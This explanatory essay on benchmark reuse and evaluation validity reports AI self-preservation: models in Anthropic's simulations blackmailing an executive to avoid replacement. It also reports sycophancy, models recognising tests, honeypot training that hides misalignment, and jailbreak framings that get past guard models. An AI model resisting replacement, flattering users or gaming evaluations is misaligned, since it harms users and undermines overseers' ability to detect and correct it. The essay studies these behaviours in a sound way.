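The match was not as close as it looked, because only about ten workers had judged each image, so its measured selection frequency was partly luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) why this noise made the new set harder. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates were raw search results, many of them poor examples of their category. Among images that seven or eight out of ten workers accepted, the new candidates were therefore more likely than the ImageNet images to be mediocre examples that had scored well by chance.

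Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair ones that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. Their recorded flips match those of the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time. This is regression to the mean again, in a test set that researchers had built to check for a different bias.

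They also work out the size of the effect in a simplified case. If $n$ workers judge each image, a share $n/(n+c)$ of the images in the new set have the true frequencies of ImageNet, and the rest have those of the raw pool. The constant $c$ is larger when the images in the pool are more alike. With $c = 4$, the new set is 71% ImageNet-like with ten workers and 91% with forty, and no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

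To test the explanation, the researchers had 40 new workers judge each image. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had seemed about 2 points easier to recognise than the original, was between 4 and 5 points harder. They also repeated the earlier study's matching on its own data, using five judgments per image instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as the explanation predicts.

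They then estimated what the drop would have been if the true frequencies had matched:

| Method | Remaining drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original matching | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 new judgments | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for bias (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points |

The last figure has a margin of ±1.5 points. After this correction, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, so the apparent advantage of later models also disappeared.

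Engstrom and colleagues can't say what causes the remaining 3.6 points. Some may come from overfitting of the uniform kind that the earlier study could not rule out. Some may come from a real difference between the two sets of photographs, or from further noise, since their model doesn't account for some workers accepting more images than others. Even if all of it were overfitting, years of competition over one set of images would have inflated scores by about 4 points, much less than a change in how researchers sampled the photographs did.

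### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions have the random split that ImageNet lacked. The organisers publish the test items without the correct answers, which they divide into two parts. Contestants submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and a public leaderboard shows their scores on one part. Their scores on the other part stay private until the competition ends and determine the final ranking. If the division is random, the two parts are equally difficult apart from chance, so a consistent gap between public and private scores must come from contestants adapting to the public part.

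Blum and Hardt examined one competition in detail, in which 200 teams predicted how people would rate photographs. The test set had a public part of 3,600 items and a private part of 8,400. Among the 1,785 valid submissions, the leading entries scored slightly worse on the public part than on the private part, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

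*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison across more than a hundred competitions held over several years. It too found little evidence of substantial overfitting, a result it called somewhat surprising. This is the best evidence that repeated testing does less harm than the theory allows, because differences in difficulty can't mask overfitting or be mistaken for it.

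Kaggle helps limit overfitting, though, by restricting how often a team may submit. Contestants also know that the private score decides who wins, so they have a reason not to chase small gains on the public board. A team with fewer submissions can also gain less by guessing. If one attacker had made all 1,785 submissions in the photograph competition, and the items had been yes/no questions, the attack described above would have reached 71% by guessing. Teams averaged nine submissions each, and with nine the same attack reaches less than 52%.

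The public leaderboard isn't always trustworthy either. Blum and Hardt mention many posts on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017), a paper on how contestants can exploit the scores a leaderboard reports, recommends that organisers rank contestants only on items that never counted towards those scores.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The way researchers use a test set may help limit overfitting from reuse. Recht and colleagues suggest that the field tends to build only on results that clearly beat the previous best, so small lucky gains do not accumulate. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm enforces the same habit. Recht and colleagues also note that researchers test only a small fraction of possible models. Researchers train these models by similar methods on the same fixed training data, so few could fit the quirks of a test set they never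 trained on.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer a related explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They found that ImageNet models agree with one another far more than their accuracies alone would suggest. When two equally good models are right and wrong on mostly the same images, their scores can differ only slightly by chance. If $d$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right, the noise in the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Two models with 75% accuracy and independent errors would have $d = 37.5\%$, which gives noise of 0.6 points on 10,000 images. With $d = 5\%$, the noise is 0.2 points. The random answer sets in the leaderboard attack disagree on half of all items, which is why the attack had so much chance variation to exploit. Rogers and colleagues describe the resulting theorem as an improved bound for models that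 overlap heavily.

Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring one of their explanations over the other. All of these explanations depend on how people happened to work, and none guarantees that reusing the next test set will cause as little overfitting.

### Language models and contaminated tests

One of these explanations is much weaker for language models. ImageNet researchers mostly shared a fixed set of training images, but the developers of a language model choose their own training data, which usually includes a large part of the public web. Published test items and their answers can end up in that data, which is called contamination. It can inflate a score even if the developers run the test only once.

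An early check used GSM8k, a public set of grade-school maths word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned a new set, GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty, and kept it private. The revised paper reports that accuracy fell by as much as 8% on the new problems, down from 13% in the first version. Several families of models did consistently worse on GSM1k, and the models most likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time, all long since replaced, showed little or no drop.

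Software repair tests are more exposed, because their items come from public code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found over 85% of the source repositories for six such benchmarks in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code. Their method estimates which items a model has probably seen, even if its developer kept the training data secret. It first prompts the model to complete unusual snippets that recur within a repository. If the model reproduces many of them exactly, it has probably trained on that repository. The method then checks whether the official repair for each bug was still in the code on the model's training cutoff date. On three models with known training data, it separated seen from unseen items well, with a false alarm rate below 10%.

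They applied this to the leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, two collections of real bugs. When they removed the items that a model had probably seen, the share of medium-difficulty bugs fixed fell by more than a fifth for most of the top ten systems, so a system that had fixed 50% would now fix less than 40%. The drop shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise much better.

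The comparison doesn't completely isolate memorisation. The removed bugs are those whose repairs stayed in the code, and they may be easier than bugs whose repairs programmers later rewrote. If so, even a model that had seen none of the removed bugs would show some of the drop, and this part of the drop would shrink as models became able to fix the harder bugs. Trying both groups of bugs on a model trained before any of the repairs existed would help measure this.

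Safety tests have produced a much larger gap. A guard model is a classifier that reads requests to a chatbot and blocks the harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new and the rest came from public collections. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Because there were so few new prompts, Young puts the margin of error on them at about 8 points, so chance could explain Granite's gap but not Qwen3Guard's gap of 57 points.

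The two groups of prompts also differ in how many were harmless, about 500 of the public prompts and 10 of the new ones. This explains only a little of the gap for Qwen3Guard. Even if Qwen3Guard had labeled every harmless prompt in both groups safe, it would have caught about 85% of the harmful public prompts and 29% of the harmful new ones.

More important, the new prompts may simply be harder than the public ones, in which case a guard model that had never seen the public prompts might also do worse on the new ones. Young wanted to test guard models against sophisticated attacks, so many of his prompts present a harmful request as academic research or a corporate security exercise, while many of the public prompts are jailbreaks that people posted in 2022 and 2023. He suggests that contamination of the training data may explain the lower scores, but his design can't separate contamination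 from difficulty. The wide variation between guard models gives his suggestion some support, since greater difficulty alone should have lowered every model's score, though perhaps not equally. A fairer test would add new prompts in the old styles, as GSM1k did for arithmetic.

Qwen3Guard's score of 91% on the public collections was a poor guide to how it would handle framings outside them, which attackers will use. For someone deciding whether to rely on a guard model, it may not matter much whether the cause is memorisation or difficulty. A developer who wants to improve the model needs to know, because memorisation would call for fresh test items, while difficulty would call for training on a wider range of attacks.

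### How a small post-failure benchmark differs

The travel company has 100 questions, and ImageNet's researchers had 50,000 images. The worst-case error depends on $k/n$, so it is the same for eight rounds of testing on 100 questions as for 4,000 rounds on 50,000 images. On yes/no items, the leaderboard attack could raise the score from guessing from 50% to about 59% in either case. The engineers are not attacking their own test, but if they keep a rewording because it fixed two more questions, they are relying on a difference that chance could easily produce.

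Only one team works on the refund questions, and every round feeds into the same assistant. Kaggle submissions are spread across many teams, and each team learns mainly from its own. Many researchers also tried ImageNet methods on their own pictures, so they would have noticed if a method worked only on ImageNet's validation images. The travel company's refund paragraph probably won't get that kind of outside test, because nobody else is likely to reuse it.

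The engineers also tune far more directly than Kaggle contestants, who submit predictions and get back only a score. The engineers read each wrong answer, work out what the right one would have been, and write an instruction to produce it. The error bounds above assume that developers learn about the test only through scores, so they don't cover this. At the extreme, the engineers could copy all 100 correct answers into the assistant's instructions and get a perfect score in one round.

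How much of this risk becomes overfitting depends on the kind of fix. A short paragraph of instructions can't contain 100 separate answers. Suppose two plain sentences about the refund policy cut the errors from 50 to 5, and a rerun of the old instructions still gives far more than 5. Those sentences probably work for other refund questions of the same kind. Retraining the model on hundreds of examples modelled on the test, or adding a long list of special cases, makes it much easier to fit the test's details.

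The reassuring evidence from ImageNet is also mostly about how models rank, whereas a company that reports an error rate of 5% is making a claim about absolute performance. The ImageNet models kept the same order on the new test set, but their accuracy dropped by more than 11 points, mostly because of how the researchers had selected the images. Another team that collected refund questions under the same written instructions might find that the assistant gets 15% of them wrong, even if the engineers had not overfitted.

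## GPT-4o's sycophancy: how the choice of measure changes the size of the fix

Two teams can test the same chatbot on the same questions and report different error rates because they count different things as errors. This happens easily with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good advice. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a false claim, or it may tell a man who insulted his sister that he did nothing wrong. A fix for the first problem may do little about the second.

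### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the new version was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as too flattering or agreeable. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, described a broader failure in which the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

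OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

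Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which score a model's responses to fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company released the new version based on the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

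Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy. But the company had no way to measure how well its models followed it. After the incident, OpenAI had to decide which conversations to test, what a grader should count as sycophantic, and how bad a response had to be to count. These are forking analysis choices if different results would have led the company to choose differently.

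### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI undid the April update by restoring the old version. It then trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic than GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training.

It reported two measures. The offline score is based on responses to a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad response. The live measure is how often sycophancy appeared in a random sample of responses to real users during early trials. In the table below, gpt-5-main is the fast version of the model and gpt-5-thinking is the version that reasons before it answers. The reductions in the offline score are calculated from the two scores beside them.

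| Model and measure | GPT-4o | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main, offline score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% |
| gpt-5-thinking, offline score | 0.145 | 0.040 | 72% |
| gpt-5-main, live prevalence, free users | not published | not published | 69% |
| gpt-5-main, live prevalence, paid users | not published | not published | 75% |

According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI claims that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. Three of the four figures support that claim, but the offline score for gpt-5-main falls just short of it. The live figures are the better basis for a general claim because they come from a random sample of real use. They also show that this offline test did not exaggerate the gain. OpenAI measured GPT-4o again for the comparison, so regression to the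 mean from an old baseline does not explain the improvement.

The comparison is with the most recent GPT-4o, though, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so it measures progress since the rollback. The live figures also leave out the initial rate of sycophancy. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

A bigger gap is that OpenAI does not explain in the card what its grader counted as sycophantic. If the company used similar graders for training and for both tests, all the figures leave out the same kinds of sycophancy. A model trained to avoid obvious praise might still accept a user's one-sided account of a quarrel, and a grader that checks only for praise would miss this in live traffic too.

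The way a developer summarizes scores also changes the apparent size of the fix. Suppose a grader rates each response from 0 to 1, and a fix lowers every sycophantic response from 0.6 to 0.4 while the rest stay at 0. The average score falls by a third. If the developer instead counts responses that score above 0.5, the fix appears to eliminate sycophancy, but with a cut-off of 0.3 it appears to have no effect.

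### System cards in 2026

OpenAI later tested for related problems. In October 2025, it published an addendum on sensitive conversations, with new evaluation sets for emotional reliance (an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) and other problems. OpenAI said its work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%. A sycophantic model may encourage emotional reliance, but a model can flatter a user's business plan without making the user dependent.

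OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's August update, reports scores for emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI simulates a long conversation with a difficult user and measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. For emotional reliance, the share was 98.9% for the previous default model, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and 96.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the two as largely comparable. However, the share of messages that broke the policies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, about three and a half times as high, although OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant.

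On self-harm, the compliance score fell significantly, from 96.7% to 90.1%. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It had built the simulated conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also doesn't consider scores from different system cards generally comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats these warnings and reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance. None of these scores shows whether the reduction in sycophancy reported in 2025 has lasted.

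Changing only the unit of measurement can also greatly change the measured size of an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

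Suppose the 23% is a relative fall in the error rate per claim. In an invented example, the old model makes 20 claims per response and gets 5% of them wrong. If the errors are independent, 64% of its responses ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) contain at least one. The new model gets 3.85% of its claims wrong but makes 25 per response, so 62.5% of its responses contain an error. A reader who checks a single claim benefits more from the new model than one who needs the whole answer to be right.

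### Independent definitions of sycophancy

Academic researchers first measured sycophancy mostly with factual questions, checking whether a model repeated a user's mistaken belief or dropped its answer when the user objected. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment with ten models and seven tasks in which asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average.

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tests sycophancy in mathematics by asking models to prove false statements. A language model produced the statements by altering problems from advanced competitions, and experts checked them. GPT-5 did best, but still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. A single model's rate can't show how much difference OpenAI's training made. The rate also reflects more than sycophancy, since a model may attempt a proof because it didn't notice the error.

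*ELEPHANT* (2025) tests models on personal advice rather than factual questions. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image people want others to accept. One of its datasets comes from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had condemned a person's conduct, the eight models tested approved of it in 42% of cases on average, ranging from 18% to 65%. Across the study's advice questions, the models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, far more often than human respondents did.

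Those two results show how much the measured rate of sycophancy depends on its definition. A reply that begins "I can see why you were hurt" and then tells the user to apologise is validating, but it doesn't endorse what the user did. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), which uses ELEPHANT to test a method of steering models, also lists two other behaviours that the benchmark scores separately: giving vague responses when the user needs clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing without question. A fix could therefore make a model blunter without making it less likely to accept a false premise.

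*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong et al., 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, which tests how models respond when a user keeps pushing. It has 500 conversations of five turns each, covering debates, unethical stereotypes and questions with a false premise. The benchmark measures the turn on which a model first abandons its position and the number of times it changes sides. These two measures can rank models differently. For example, a model that gives in on the second turn and stays there gives in sooner, but changes sides less often, than one that holds out until the fourth turn and switches back on the fifth.

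*FIGS* (2026) points out that in SYCON Bench's debates, the simulated user repeats one general disagreement and never gives a valid reason to change position, so every change counts as a failure. A fix that made a model too stubborn to accept a good argument would still get a perfect score.

Smaller choices in a test's design can also affect how much sycophancy it measures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* notes that each existing benchmark fixes the number of turns, the wording of the objection and whether the user names a rival answer. It cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially depending on whether the same input is presented as a question or an assertion. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses ELEPHANT's forum posts to compare the same models through their chat interface and through the API, which software developers use. The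 comparison is relevant to GPT-4o because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, which a test of isolated messages would miss.

ELEPHANT and SYCON Bench both first appeared in May 2025, three months before GPT-5, so their original results can't confirm or refute OpenAI's 64 to 75%. Some outside evidence points towards improvement. Digital Trends reports, without giving figures, that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These findings are compatible with GPT-5's 29% on BrokenMath, since a model can stop flattering troubled users and still accept false theorems.

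### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken's warning about single analyses applies to a developer who picks just one of these measures after seeing the data.

A significance test at the 5% level should pass a useless fix 5% of the time, provided the analyst would run the same test whatever the data look like. Gelman and Loken write the data as $y$ and the choices the analyst makes after seeing them as $\phi(y)$. The analyst reports $T(y;\phi(y))$ but calculates its significance as if the choices had been fixed. The correct error rate depends on what the analyst would have done if the data had been different.

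Suppose a developer tries a useless fix on two equally large sets of prompts, one about personal advice and one about facts. Before running any significance test, she sees that the score improved more on advice. She reasons that the incident was about advice, so she runs one test on that set. If the score had improved more on facts, she would have reasoned that false beliefs matter most and tested that set instead. Because she always tests the set with the larger improvement, the useless fix passes if it would have passed on either set. The chance of this is $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%, nearly double the nominal 5%, even though she ran only one test and had a sensible reason for choosing it.

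The false-positive rate rises quickly as analysts get more choices. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated experiments in which there was no effect. An analyst who could choose between two related outcome measures, or average them, got a significant result 9.5% of the time. One who could also add participants if the first result wasn't significant, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions did so 60.7% of the time. The researchers also used such choices on real data from 20 students to reach the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people almost a year and a half younger.

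Their simulated analyst searches for a significant result. *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) measured how much results vary when analysts have no such motive. Twenty-nine teams used the same records to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Their estimates of the odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their estimates.

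The teams in the football study all used the same data to answer the same question. Developers who measure sycophancy also choose the question and collect the data, so their results could differ more.

### Thirty-six ways to test one fix

A company that has trained a model to be less sycophantic could define sycophancy as agreeing with false beliefs, endorsing bad conduct or yielding to pressure. It could test the model on a public benchmark, on conversations that users complained about or on a random sample of traffic. It could use either of two language models as the grader, and it could count every sycophantic response or only severe ones. These choices allow $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 36$ analyses, and an honest engineer could defend any of them.

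If the fix does nothing and the 36 tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of them at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84.$$

Real tests of one model are not independent, which lowers the figure. Two graders that read the same responses will mostly agree, and every response that counts as severe also counts under the looser threshold, so a set of responses that passes one test by luck tends to pass others too. If the test results are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of passing at least one test for improvement is about 42%. It falls to about 22% at a correlation of 0.8, and to 5% if all the tests always agree.

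A useless fix passes an average of 1.8 out of 36 tests, however correlated the tests are. Correlation bunches the passes together, so more useless fixes pass none and a few pass many. A company that reports success on five closely related measures may therefore have much less evidence than it seems to.

Someone who knew there were 36 options could test each one at a significance level of 0.05/36, or about 0.14%. This would keep the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. But Gelman and Loken's analyst usually has no list of the options, because she never thought about the ones the data gave her no reason to consider.

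These calculations are about useless fixes that pass by luck, and GPT-5's training probably wasn't one of them. OpenAI published no sample sizes or confidence intervals for its sycophancy figures, but reductions of 64 to 75% both on fixed messages and in live traffic are unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of measure still matters when a fix works. If a fix cuts flattery by 70% and agreement with false beliefs by 20%, a large enough test will measure both accurately, but publishing only the flattery figure would be misleading. Developers can avoid this by publishing both figures.

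### Changing a measure for good reasons

A developer could reply that incidents are how one learns what to measure. This was true in April 2025, when OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. If it had refused to write one because it had already seen the failure, it would have had no way to check its next model for the same problem. The Hong and FIGS benchmarks also show that criticism can improve a measure. A test that penalizes stubbornness as well as giving in is a better guide to whether a model advises well, even though researchers thought of it after seeing what the earlier test left out.

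OpenAI had reasons to measure sycophancy that did not depend on how well GPT-5 would score. It had objected to the behaviour in writing before the incident, and users then reported harm from it. The change of measure would be a problem if GPT-5's scores had influenced it, for example if OpenAI had seen them under several definitions before deciding which one captured the real problem.

Changing the measure also means recalculating the baseline. If the travel company decides that "you may be eligible for a refund" is not a false promise, the engineers have to regrade the old answers, because some of the original 50 errors may disappear. If they also report the result under the old rule, readers can see how much depends on the change. If particular answers led the engineers to change the rule, they should test the new one on fresh answers, and they can finalize it in writing before collecting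 them.

Correcting a grader's mistakes is harder to judge, because people tend to look for mistakes when a score disappoints them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, although its rules allow such translations. That is a sound reason to distrust the score, and OpenAI left it in the table with a note. But the same kind of mistake can raise a score, and a team that checks only disappointing results will miss the errors that favor its model. Checking a random sample of grades from both models, without knowing which model wrote each response, would catch errors in both directions.

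## Claude's blackmail tests: training on cases like the test

The most direct way to raise a test score is to train the model on cases that resemble the test. Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude models would blackmail people in simulations. It also ran a separate, much broader assessment, so its results show how far this kind of fix generalized in a leading commercial model.

### The 2025 scenarios

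Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers by giving each one control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions were to serve American interests. It then learned from emails that the company was adopting a global outlook and would replace it that day with a model that had the opposite goals. It also learned that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

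The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so at similar rates. The researchers found no such misbehaviour when the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

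The researchers had removed the harmless options that an ordinary situation would offer, so the 96% blackmail rate was not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail an ordinary customer. Anthropic had seen no blackmail like this in real use.

### Training on near copies of the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues describe Anthropic's attempts at a fix. They measured each attempt on three honeypot tests, staged situations that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

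The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's own responses, used a second model to discard those in which the assistant chose the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. Every example showed an assistant rejecting an unethical option much like those in the test, yet the rate fell only to 15%.

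The researchers then changed how they produced the responses. They added a passage to the model's instructions while it was answering, such as one about working openly and leaving final decisions to humans, and deleted it before training on the answers. The new answers more often explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the old ones had tended to ignore that option. Training on the new answers worked much better, and using more of the same data lowered the rate further.

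| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with better-reasoned responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The 85-million-token version almost solved the problem on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near copies of the honeypots didn't improve the model's results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment.

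For this assessment, an AI auditor stages conversations with the model under test. It can play the user, write the model's instructions and invent the results of the model's tool calls. Another model then scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* describes one version that used 830 transcripts and 18 measures, including deceiving users, helping with misuse, sabotaging Anthropic and trying to avoid being shut down. A summary measure called misaligned behaviour covers many kinds of misconduct.

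In the notation of the first section, the benchmark failure rate fell from $b_0 = 22\%$ to $b_1 = 1\%$, but the assessment detected no improvement in the failure rate in the wider population. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The training data in the last row of the table is quite different. A user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice, and Claude has no tools and takes no action. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests responding faster with measures that are easy to reverse, and advises the engineer to find out why an earlier automated response caused a blackout.

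With 3 million tokens of such conversations, the model did as well on the honeypots as it had with 85 million tokens of near copies. The report's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but its later figures imply about 1%. The model trained on these conversations also had the best score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment, ahead of Sonnet 4 and the models trained on near copies.

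The subject of the conversations mattered less than the quality of the answers. After drafting each answer, Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely. Without this rewriting, the trained model misbehaved on 19% of honeypots, hardly better than the original 22%. Without a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate rose only to 2%, within the margin of error.

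This comparison distinguishes between two explanations that fit the same honeypot score. A model might do well because it has learned how to act in stories about an assistant facing replacement, or because it has become less willing to do harm to reach a goal. Someone who saw only a 1% rate for each model would judge the two fixes equally good.

### What a perfect score is worth after training on the test

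According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios resembling it.

How much a pass reveals depends on how often a badly behaved model would also pass. Suppose a model that behaves well everywhere always passes the blackmail test, and one that would misbehave in many other situations passes 10% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after a pass, put the chance of good behaviour at

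$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.10} \approx 91\%.$$

Now suppose the developer trains on near copies of the test, so that even the badly behaved model passes 95% of the time. The same calculation gives $1/(1+0.95)$, or 51%, so a pass provides almost no information. These numbers are invented, but they show how training can make a test much worse at detecting misalignment even if the test doesn't change.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which, unlike Sonnet 4.5, had not trained on near copies of the test.

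A failure is still informative, because if a model blackmails Kyle even after thousands of examples of not doing so, something is badly wrong. Anthropic used the honeypots this way for Haiku 4.5. It found almost perfect behaviour, with a handful of edge cases, but decided against publishing full results because it didn't trust them as positive evidence of safety. It said that poor results would have been concerning.

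Anthropic's stated reason was that Haiku 4.5 often recognised the tests. The model openly speculated about being evaluated in many runs of all three honeypot scenarios, and in about 9% of scenarios in the broader assessment. Sonnet 4.5 showed the same tendency. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal signals for concepts such as fake or suspicious content grew stronger during the model's training. When researchers suppressed these signals, misbehaviour increased in some cases. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing them raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario from 0% to about 7%.

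That is far below Sonnet 4's 79%, so recognising the test probably explains only a small part of the improvement, provided the suppression was thorough. Training on near copies may have made the tests easier to recognise, but it can't be the only cause, because Opus 4.5 never trained on those scenarios and Anthropic's system card for it reports a level of test awareness comparable to Sonnet 4.5's.

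For Opus 4.5, a perfect score is real but inconclusive evidence that training of one kind changed behaviour of another kind. A newer model may recognise the test, and its training data may also have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues chose models for their experiments whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the scenario couldn't have been in those models' pretraining data. The study drew wide attention, and later training data could include any amount of discussion of it.

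Sonnet 4.5 also improved outside the honeypots, though by less than its scores on them would suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports large improvements over earlier models on every measure of clearly harmful autonomous action in the automated assessment. This doesn't contradict the experiments, in which training on near copies alone failed to help, because the released model went through much other training besides the honeypots.

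### Choosing datasets by their honeypot scores

Honeypot results influenced which advice conversations Anthropic used, even though those conversations had little in common with the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was among the most important parts of the work. For the near copies alone, they tested two ways of filtering responses and eight extra passages of instructions. They later compared versions of the advice data, and several kinds of document about Claude's constitution, partly by how much each reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots.

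Anthropic calls the blackmail test held out, meaning the advice data and the documents contained nothing like it. But the researchers also used the honeypots to choose among datasets, so these tests served as a validation set.

Luck in choosing the dataset can explain very little of the result. If the researchers had measured twelve equally good datasets, each with a true rate of 3%, on 1,000 runs each, the best would have scored about 2% by chance. An effect that small couldn't turn 22% into 1%.

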